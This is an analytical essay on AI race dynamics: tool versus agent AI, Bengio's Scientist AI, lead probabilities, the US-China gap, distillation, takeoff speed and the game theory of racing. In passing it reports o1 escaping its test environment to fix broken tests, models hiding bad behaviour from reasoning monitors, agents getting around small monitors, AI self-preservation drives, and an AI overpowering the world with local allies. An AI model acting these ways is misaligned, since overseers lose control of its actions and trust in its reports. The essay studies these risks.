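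The economic argument has held up better. Companies began with chatbots that answered questions and then gave them ways to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies do this because it makes business sense and their users want it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and reduce costs is "irresistible". A company with no rivals would feel some of this pressure too, since its customers would also prefer finished work to advice, but it could refuse to sell agents without losing those customers to a competitor. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of hackers taking over many systems at once could slow the change.

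There were also technical causes. According to the supplement, AIs trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents, whether or not anyone wants that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. The line between tools and agents is also less clear than Karnofsky's example suggests. Branwen notes that so many drivers follow navigation apps that the apps change the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

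### Drexler's services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a way to get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of narrow services. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits. Some would help develop new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without any system in it pursuing long-term goals of its own.

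Drexler didn't claim that this would make agents harmless or prevent people from building them. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who can build well-behaved general AIs, from tools or otherwise, could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents.

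Developers moved from narrow systems towards general ones. Shah and colleagues contrast Deep Blue, which could only play chess, with language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which can translate, answer questions and write code, often without extra training for the task. A general model suits a company in a race because the company can spread the model's cost over all its customers instead of developing a separate service for each job.

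But the main cause was probably technical. Shah and colleagues cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who observed in 2019 that general methods had eventually beaten specialised ones in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, once enough computing power was available. A developer with no competitors would have seen the same result.

Parts of Drexler's proposal have survived. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does nothing but predict protein structures, and it does so more accurately than the best scientists. General models also use other software for particular jobs, but a general model often decides which jobs to do, a role Drexler hoped to do without.

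### Why a good design may never get its chance

Shah and colleagues expect developers to stay with the current paradigm, in which AI systems improve through learning and search with ever more data and computing power. One reason they give is the money already invested in it. The computing power used to train the largest models grew about fourfold a year for 14 years, and the cost of training a leading model grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. The chips, data centres and engineers this money paid for are less useful for anything else.

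As long as the current approach keeps improving, investing in it pays off sooner and with less risk than investing in an untested alternative. Shah and colleagues mention that rapidly rising costs make a cheaper approach more attractive, but they still expect the vast majority of research money to go to the current one.

A safer design could lose the competition even if ten years of development would make it just as capable, because it might never get those ten years. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes a similar case in nuclear power, where one technology took over the market although experts considered it inferior.

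Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away heat and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and some use gas to carry the heat. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to the trade publication NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

Unlike a power company, the United States Navy needed a compact reactor, for submarines that could stay under water for long periods. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the programme, favoured light water. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The navy tried liquid sodium in a second submarine, but that system leaked and the navy replaced it with a light-water reactor. By then light water had received a great deal of engineering work for reasons that had little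 to do with cheap electricity.

The Cold War then helped move the design from naval to civilian use. The American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear energy before the Soviet Union could take the lead. It gave the job to Rickover's organisation, which adapted a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in 1957. American loans and fuel guarantees encouraged European buyers to choose light water as well. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost. France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, but switched to light water in 1969. Cowan concludes that light water was already entrenched by the time the other technologies were ready for the market.

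The economic mechanism is increasing returns, meaning that a technology gets better or cheaper the more people use it. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100 and the first gas-cooled plant would cost 90. For both types, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the latest plant by 10 percent. The eighth light-water plant then costs about 73. A buyer choosing between that and a first gas-cooled plant at 90 will pick light water, even though the eighth gas-cooled plant would have cost only 66.

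Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows how cheap the rival reactors would have become with the same experience. AI also differs from nuclear power because a reactor may run for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months and so have frequent chances to switch designs. A new AI design is more likely to be adopted if it can use the chips, data and training methods that companies already have.

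### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio makes this claim for Scientist AI, the design he and his colleagues are developing at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. It would use the same hardware, network architectures and raw text as an ordinary language model, but would differ in how developers label the text and what they train the system to do.

Ordinary models learn to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people like. Bengio thinks imitation can give them human drives, such as self-preservation, and that seeking approval can give them other unwanted goals. The core of Scientist AI, called the Predictor, instead estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In its training data, most text is marked as "someone claimed X", while things like proved theorems, the outputs of computer programs and scientific measurements are stated as "X". If many people in the data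 write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to find the best explanation for why they wrote it, which, given the other evidence, is that they are mistaken.

Training scores the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, so what people do with its answers never affects the score. This is supposed to avoid an old problem with question-answering AIs. A system rewarded for predicting the future correctly might lie to people to make the world easier to predict. Once the Predictor is in use, ordinary code also uses it to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks anything above a chosen level of risk. LawZero calls this check a guardrail.

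Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training directly pushes it to do so. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that people build around the Predictor.

Demand for agents has already changed how Bengio presents the plan. He used to emphasise that the Predictor has no goals and could serve as a safe oracle. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, he agreed that the world is demanding agents and described how to make one. The system would use the Predictor to find an action likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then take it. This restores the step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out, much as one would expect from Branwen's argument.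 Bengio still hopes to keep the safety guarantees.

The possible versions of Scientist AI differ in what they would cost and in how far the mathematics supports them.

| Version | Main cost | Mathematical support |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail for an existing agent | Up to about twice the computing power | An early version would probably not meet all the conditions |
| Existing model with further Scientist AI training | Much less than training from scratch | No guarantee, only test results |
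| New full-scale Predictor | Billions of dollars | The proof applies if its assumptions hold |
| Agent built from the Predictor | Computing power similar to that of the leading models | Bengio expects a similar guarantee, but the published proof doesn't cover it |

LawZero is starting with the guardrail, which companies could add to their existing systems. Wiblin explained why many safety researchers prefer such additions. If they reduce the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent, they achieve four times as much as a perfect design that later removes the remaining 10 percent. Bengio replied that people should work on both. He also doubts that the additions will keep working as models get smarter. A clever agent may find ways around a small monitor, while a monitor as capable as the agent doubles the cost and, if developers train it in the ordinary way, may be no more honest than the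 agent.

Bengio blames competition for the leading companies' lack of interest in Scientist AI. From talking to people who work there, he believes they are so busy keeping up that they focus only on small changes to the current recipe. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it produced more capable AI. Their reluctance fits both explanations. When the two men spoke, LawZero had not yet published the mathematics, and there was no large Scientist AI for a company to test. Wiblin also suggested that a company far behind its rivals might gamble on a different approach, but neither man could name an obvious candidate.

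It is still unclear how much performance Scientist AI would lose by being designed for safety. Bengio expects it to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size because it reasons in a more structured way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But customers also want their work done, and a system that withholds answers when it is unsure will leave some of it undone. Its users may switch to one that guesses. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with existing open models of the same size, which should give a first indication of how much performance is lost.

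So far, governments have been more willing to pay than companies. LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropists by April, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. Ministers from both countries praised the project as a contribution to their technological sovereignty, so rivalry between countries seems to have helped a design that rivalry between companies had held back. Government funding fits slightly awkwardly with LawZero's stated reason for being a non-profit, which BetaKit reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* is to protect itself from both market and government pressures.

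Bengio estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars are enough to show that the idea works, but not to build a competitive model from scratch. He isn't relying on the design to win in the market, and he called for a slowdown in AI development in a CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

### Reasoning in readable text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, which lets developers check the reasoning for signs of a dangerous plan. A future model might work faster by passing internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. If a rival made this work, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable might need more time or computing power than the rival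 for every answer. A lead of a few months can make up for a single delay, but this disadvantage would continue for as long as the company sold the product.

Readable reasoning has survived largely because it is useful and the alternative is technically difficult. Shah and colleagues point out that current architectures can process large amounts of text in parallel during training, but that this limits their ability to carry out long sequences of internal steps. Writing the steps down is one way around the limit. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might lose some of the speed of parallel training. The alignment tax on keeping the text is therefore probably small or zero for now, but a new architecture could change that.

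The text can also stay readable but become less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using such monitors as a training signal. A company under pressure to fix an embarrassing fault before its next release might be tempted to train on them anyway.

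Bengio makes a different complaint, that nothing forces ordinary written reasoning to be a sound argument for the answer. Scientist AI would break its reasoning into separate plain-language statements and estimate how likely each is to be true. Users could read the statements like the outline of a proof. He expects this to make the answers better as well as easier to check, and if he is right, rivals will have a commercial reason to copy it.

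## How likely is any one project to be first?

The earlier example simply gave projects A, B and C chances of 20, 30 and 50 percent of finishing first. In real debates, people usually hear that one company is three months ahead of another, or that America is seven months ahead of China, and assume that the leader will win. How safe that assumption is depends on how much the finishing dates could still change.

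### Turning a lead into a probability

Suppose two projects have expected finishing dates L months apart. Each date has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ months, so each project has about a two-thirds chance of finishing within σ months of its expected date. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two dates has a standard deviation of σ√2. The leader's chance of finishing first is then

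Φ(L/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With a lead of three months and a σ of 12, the fraction is about 0.18 and the leader wins 57 percent of the time. A lead of seven months raises that to 66 percent. If σ is only 3, the same seven months give the leader a 95 percent chance. A lead therefore predicts the winner much better near the end of a race, when the dates are fairly certain, than years before.

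The errors are probably not independent, because AI companies use similar chips, network designs and training methods. If one company hits a problem that takes two years to solve, the others probably will too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. A simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. Much of that disagreement is about how hard the work is, which will affect every project.

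If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference falls to σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Delays that affect both projects cancel out, so the leader is more likely to finish first. Here are the leader's chances against a single rival.

| Lead | σ = 12, ρ = 0 | σ = 12, ρ = 0.5 | σ = 12, ρ = 0.9 | σ = 3, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| 7 months | 66% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
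| 13 months | 78% | 86% | 99% | over 99% |

A project's chance of being first falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. With a σ of 12 months and independent errors, a project that is three months ahead of three equally placed rivals has a 57 percent chance of beating any given one of them, but only a 32 percent chance of beating all three. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, its chance of beating all three is 49 percent.

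Shared methods are bad news for a project that is far behind. If it trails by 24 months and σ is 12, it still has an 8 percent chance against a single leader when the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, it has almost no chance. A company in that position might reasonably gamble on an unusual design, as Wiblin suggested in his conversation with Bengio, because copying the leader's methods more or less guarantees that it will lose. (Surprises in technology are more common than a normal curve implies, so "almost no chance" is too pessimistic.)

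### The leading companies keep changing places

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score. xAI's Grok 4 passed it in July, OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-5 in August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro went ahead in November. Some of these changes may be noise. Grok 4 scored 147.4 and o3 scored 146.8, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

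Anthropic took the lead in 2026. Its Claude Fable 5 topped a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis in July, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, places its successor, Fable 5.2, first in late November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company has more influence on the rest of the industry when it is ahead, although being ahead also speeds everyone up. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called the delay substantial because American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. He had some reason to stress these small gaps,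 since they make the delay look like a bigger sacrifice, but the turnover at the top of the rankings is consistent with his account.

L in the formula is the gap between the projects' expected finishing dates, which can differ a lot from the gap today. Suppose project A scores 160 on some index, project B scores 155, and the finish is at 200. If both gain 15 points a year, A finishes in 32 months and B in 36. If B gains 18 points a year instead, it finishes in 30 months, ahead of A. If A gains 18 and B gains 15, A finishes more than nine months ahead.

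Growth rates are hard to estimate from a handful of models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to each company's scores on Epoch AI's scale and found Anthropic improving by 25 points a year and OpenAI by 14.3. But leaving out a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, cuts Anthropic's figure to 18.1, so anyone who extends these lines for several years is relying heavily on one result.

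### The American lead over China

The ranking of countries has been much more stable. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

In the summer of 2026, it looked to many people as if the gap between American and Chinese AI had closed. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. Caixin Global (2026) had reported in April that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. In July, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a separate estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.

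A difference in test scores doesn't translate directly into a lead in months. When a test has a maximum of 100, good models bunch together near the top, and going from 94 to 97 means halving the mistakes. The choice of tests also matters. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and none was a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

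The two general indexes also differ. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and on its index Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind. Epoch AI accounts for each test's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and on its index Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Moonshot presented the model as comparable to the best American ones, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment had put its cyber capabilities about six months behind.

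| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's scale | 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, cyber capabilities | about 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |

All of these gaps are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long China will need to reach the current American level, and it can be longer. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. IFP expected them to match it by the end of 2026.

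Some of the narrowing was real. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI likewise found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026. But the gap also varies with release dates, looking smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. By late November, Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that difference comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

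Seven months still seems a reasonable central estimate of America's lead over China. With a σ of 12 months and a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9, that lead implies a 72 to 90 percent chance that America finishes first. If the leading American company is three months ahead of three equal domestic rivals, the same assumptions give it a 35 to 49 percent chance of beating them. Multiplying the two gives the company roughly a 25 to 44 percent chance of being first in the world. The σ is a guess, but it would have to be much smaller for any company to have a better than even chance of being first. A country can be more confident, because it is first if any of its companies is.

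### Drafting

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so it's surprising that their lead is this short. Much of the explanation is drafting, where a follower progresses more easily by learning or copying from the leader. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, borrows the word from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A company a few months behind can use efficiency improvements that the leader has shown to work, and can buy similar training data for a fraction of what the leader paid. It can also read the leader's research, hear gossip from its staff or steal its secrets.

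Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, is the channel with the most evidence. The leading companies now spend much of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of trial and error. A follower can skip much of that trial and error by training on the successful answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. It also cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

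According to an IFP estimate reported by ChinaTalk, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Going by how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch AI measured.

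That match is encouraging but doesn't confirm either part of the calculation. IFP's rate implies that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at one to two years in November 2025. At that rate a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of 14 to 29 months, and Chinese companies would have to make up seven to 22 months to end up seven months behind. They might do so through drafting, their own inventions or more efficient use of chips. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

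Some people who train models think outsiders overstate how much distillation matters. Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described is hard to judge, since nobody knows how much other use went unnoticed. But a good start may let a company with few chips do much less reinforcement learning. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's estimate.

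Drafting shrinks L, which helps the follower, but it also ties the follower's progress to the leader's. This raises the correlation between their dates, which helps the leader. With a σ of 12, a leader that is 13 months ahead of an independent rival has a 78 percent chance of winning. If the rival halves the gap by copying and the correlation rises to 0.9, the leader's chance rises to 89 percent. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may move faster than the boat for a while but never overtakes it. To win, a follower that drafts has to make an advance of its own near the end.

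American companies are trying to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and looks for accounts that harvest their answers, and early evidence suggests that this has reduced the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning helps less with coding, because customers still see the code and the actions a model takes, and a Chinese company can check the code by running it. How an American slowdown would affect the gap between the two countries therefore depends partly on how much China would lose by having fewer new models to copy.

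### Models that outsiders can't see

Public rankings cover only the models that companies let others test, so anyone who used them in March 2026 to estimate Anthropic's chances left out its best model, Mythos. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back for four months in all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

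ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. That would make the lead about nine months and raise America's chance of being first from 90 to 95 percent in the calculation with a correlation of 0.9. The two months are a personal estimate. Outsiders also have no good way to check what companies tell them about private work. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's latest delay, since only the company knows when it had planned to start training.

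Private models matter more once they help with AI research. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. IFP describes mixed evidence from August, with Anthropic's own tests showing its Mythos models on a steeper trend but Epoch AI's tests showing no recent acceleration.

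A lead can stay the same length when research speeds up. Suppose a project's speed doubles once its models reach a certain level, and the same happens to its rival seven months later. The rival then reaches every later level seven months after the leader. But each project now makes twice as much progress in seven months, so the gap in capability is twice as wide. Both projects also finish sooner, which leaves less time for luck to change their order. If this cuts σ from 12 to 6 months, the leader's chance of finishing first rises from 66 to 80 percent, assuming independent errors.

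The lead grows if automation helps the leader more than the follower. This could well happen, because a company with 16 times the computing power can run many more AI researchers. It could also happen if the leader keeps its best research model private so rivals can't copy it.

### Forecasting the winner

Forecasts about leaderboards are much easier to check than forecasts about AGI. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis, but doesn't give a probability. People could still disagree about whether this has happened. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has already topped a ranking for agentic coding, and Kimi K3 came first on WebDev Arena, which ranks models by the web pages they build. State of AI still considers it an open question whether a Chinese model will reach first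 place on a major leaderboard and stay there long enough to change how the market sees China.

Trend lines can't reliably show which project will be first either. In July, scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis index to project that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and that Chinese models as a group would pass American ones late that year. The same method showed no crossing on Epoch AI's scale. By late November, Moonshot's best model was 18 points behind Anthropic's, so the February date now looks unlikely.

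A bet on who reaches AGI first would need a much more careful rule. One forecaster might count AGI as reached when a model matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and another when a model can run an AI company's research without help. Different companies could reach those two points first. The judge would also need access to private models, since otherwise the first company to make an announcement might win. It's easier to describe a possible future than to estimate its probability. In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, America defends its advantage in computing power through tighter export controls and action against distillation. That is a condition in the sense of the first section, and Anthropic gives no probability that America will meet it.

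### Leads in earlier races

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares AI with earlier technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and space flight. The gap between first and second place varied widely. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later, in August 1949, using a design that spies had helped it copy from the American one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, less than four months before the United States launched its own. It also put the first person into orbit in April 1961, ten months before the United States did.

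Followers in AI have also been quick. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and according to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies followed with their own. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because people put much more effort into doing something once they know it is possible.

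These dates show how long others took to catch up after one project had won. A forecast for AGI also needs to account for how often the project leading a few years earlier went on to win, which the dates don't show. In the space race, the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person in orbit by 1961, but the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and the Soviet Union never did. A Moon landing needed a much larger rocket, and the Soviet lead with earlier rockets didn't carry over. If AGI depends on something that today's tests don't measure, current rankings may be just as poor a guide to who will build it first.

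## Does being first decide what happens next?

Project A's supporter promised that nobody would need to worry about C if A finished first, but that is true only if A can use its head start to stop C or make it harmless. Most arguments for winning an AI race need a similar premise, although the people who make them seldom state it.

The usual term for a lead that decides what happens next is a decisive strategic advantage, which comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A project has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing typically use other words. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *The Free World Must Prevail*,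 part of *Situational Awareness*.

### From the first AGI to power over rivals

A project that builds the first AGI must still take several steps before it controls anyone else, starting with keeping the AGI to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. On a five-level scale of security, most people put the companies at level two or three, and only level five would defeat a top-priority operation by such a state. A thief would still need the skill and the chips to improve the stolen model, but the first project would have lost much of its lead.

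The AGI then has to speed up research on its successors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of one AI, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. By simple multiplication, that equals a million extra researchers. They note that even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. But if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, extra copies of the AI will help less than extra chips.

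This speed-up must help the leader more than its followers, or the gap in capability won't widen. If the leader sells access to its AI, followers can use it for their own research. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, adds that an AI could be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because many organisations might control copies of it.

The leader would also have to turn AI capability into physical power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. That research makes it look unlikely that better AI would quickly bring military dominance. Armies need drones and other weapons in large numbers, and robotics has improved slowly. The leader would also need a way to prevent retaliation by a nuclear-armed state. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate hidden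 submarines and missile launchers, or create an effective missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

Finally, the leader has to be willing to use its advantage while it lasts. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems.

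If a project had an 80 percent chance of completing each of these five steps after completing the ones before it, its chance of completing all five would be only 33 percent.

### How the lead and the speed of takeoff combine

Bostrom takes the possibility seriously mainly because AI might improve very quickly once it reaches human level. Takeoff is the period between that point and superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* gives his equation for the speed of improvement, which is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work itself, each improvement increases optimisation power, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

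Imagine that capability doubles ten times during the takeoff, which makes it about 1,000 times higher, and that the leader is seven months ahead, roughly America's lead over China. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes four months before its rival starts, and is then 1,000 times as capable. If it lasts five years at a steady pace, capability doubles every six months, and the leader finishes only 2.2 times as capable as its rival. In general, if capability grows steadily by a factor of G over T months, a lead of L months makes the leader

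G^(L/T)

times as capable when it finishes, as long as L is no longer than T.

The result changes if the takeoff accelerates. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first doubling in a five-year takeoff takes 30 months and the last takes less than two days. The rival has completed only about three of its ten doublings when the leader finishes.

| Takeoff | Rival's doublings when the leader finishes | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
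|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 of 10 | 1,000 times |
| 14 months, steady | 5 of 10 | 32 times |
| 5 years, steady | 8.8 of 10 | 2.2 times |
| 5 years, accelerating | 3.1 of 10 | 120 times |

Bostrom therefore thought that a project could start just behind the leader and be far less capable by the time the leader reached superintelligence. The calculation leaves out copying, which would help the rival most in a long takeoff.

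Bostrom would call all four of these takeoffs moderate, since he counts minutes to days as fast and decades or centuries as slow. An older forecast in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measured takeoff from when AI could automate a fifth of AI research to when it could automate all of it. It gave about a 10 percent chance that this would take under a year, 30 percent that it would take under three years and 70 percent that it would take under ten.

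The lead a project needs depends partly on its size. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a section to *Superintelligence 7*, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By his arithmetic, a government programme with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase. He thought the 10,000-fold increase conceivable but unlikely. A small group with a new technology usually sells it, because it is worth more when more people use it. Even in wartime, allies tend to share technology until only a handful of factions remain.

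One reader replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies. Another cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that the Spanish had help from disease and many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find local allies too. The Aztecs and Incas had no warning, however. Christiano accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well against an unprepared world, but he expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

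### The case for racing and the objections to it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state is racing to AGI when the goal of getting there first drives most of what it does about advanced AI. They reconstruct the case for racing from four premises: that AGI can be built soon, that the first to control it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or likely to start.

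Supporters also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it earlier. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

If all of this is right, two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then challenge the reasoning behind these numbers.

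They grant that AGI may be feasible soon and that a rival with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, but they deny that winning makes a country secure. Even an AGI that obeys its owner could help a small group seize power, or lead a frightened rival to start a war. Competition could also push people to hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people no longer control much. A race leaves less time to make laws and treaties to prevent this.

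Racing also makes technical safety work harder. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these are much less useful to a developer that won't stop when a test finds it. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for the case where both states race.

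Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, mostly because of theft, sabotage and the size of the lead it would take. These doubts lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A supporter of racing can answer that an accelerating takeoff might turn even a short lead into a huge gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are most likely to lose control of AI during that kind of takeoff. But the supporter doesn't need a decisive advantage to be likely, because a state that sees even a 10 percent chance of permanent domination by a rival has a strong reason to prevent it.

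With the new numbers, a state gets 3 whether it races alone or neither state races, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it never does worse than holding back and does better if the other state races, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race.

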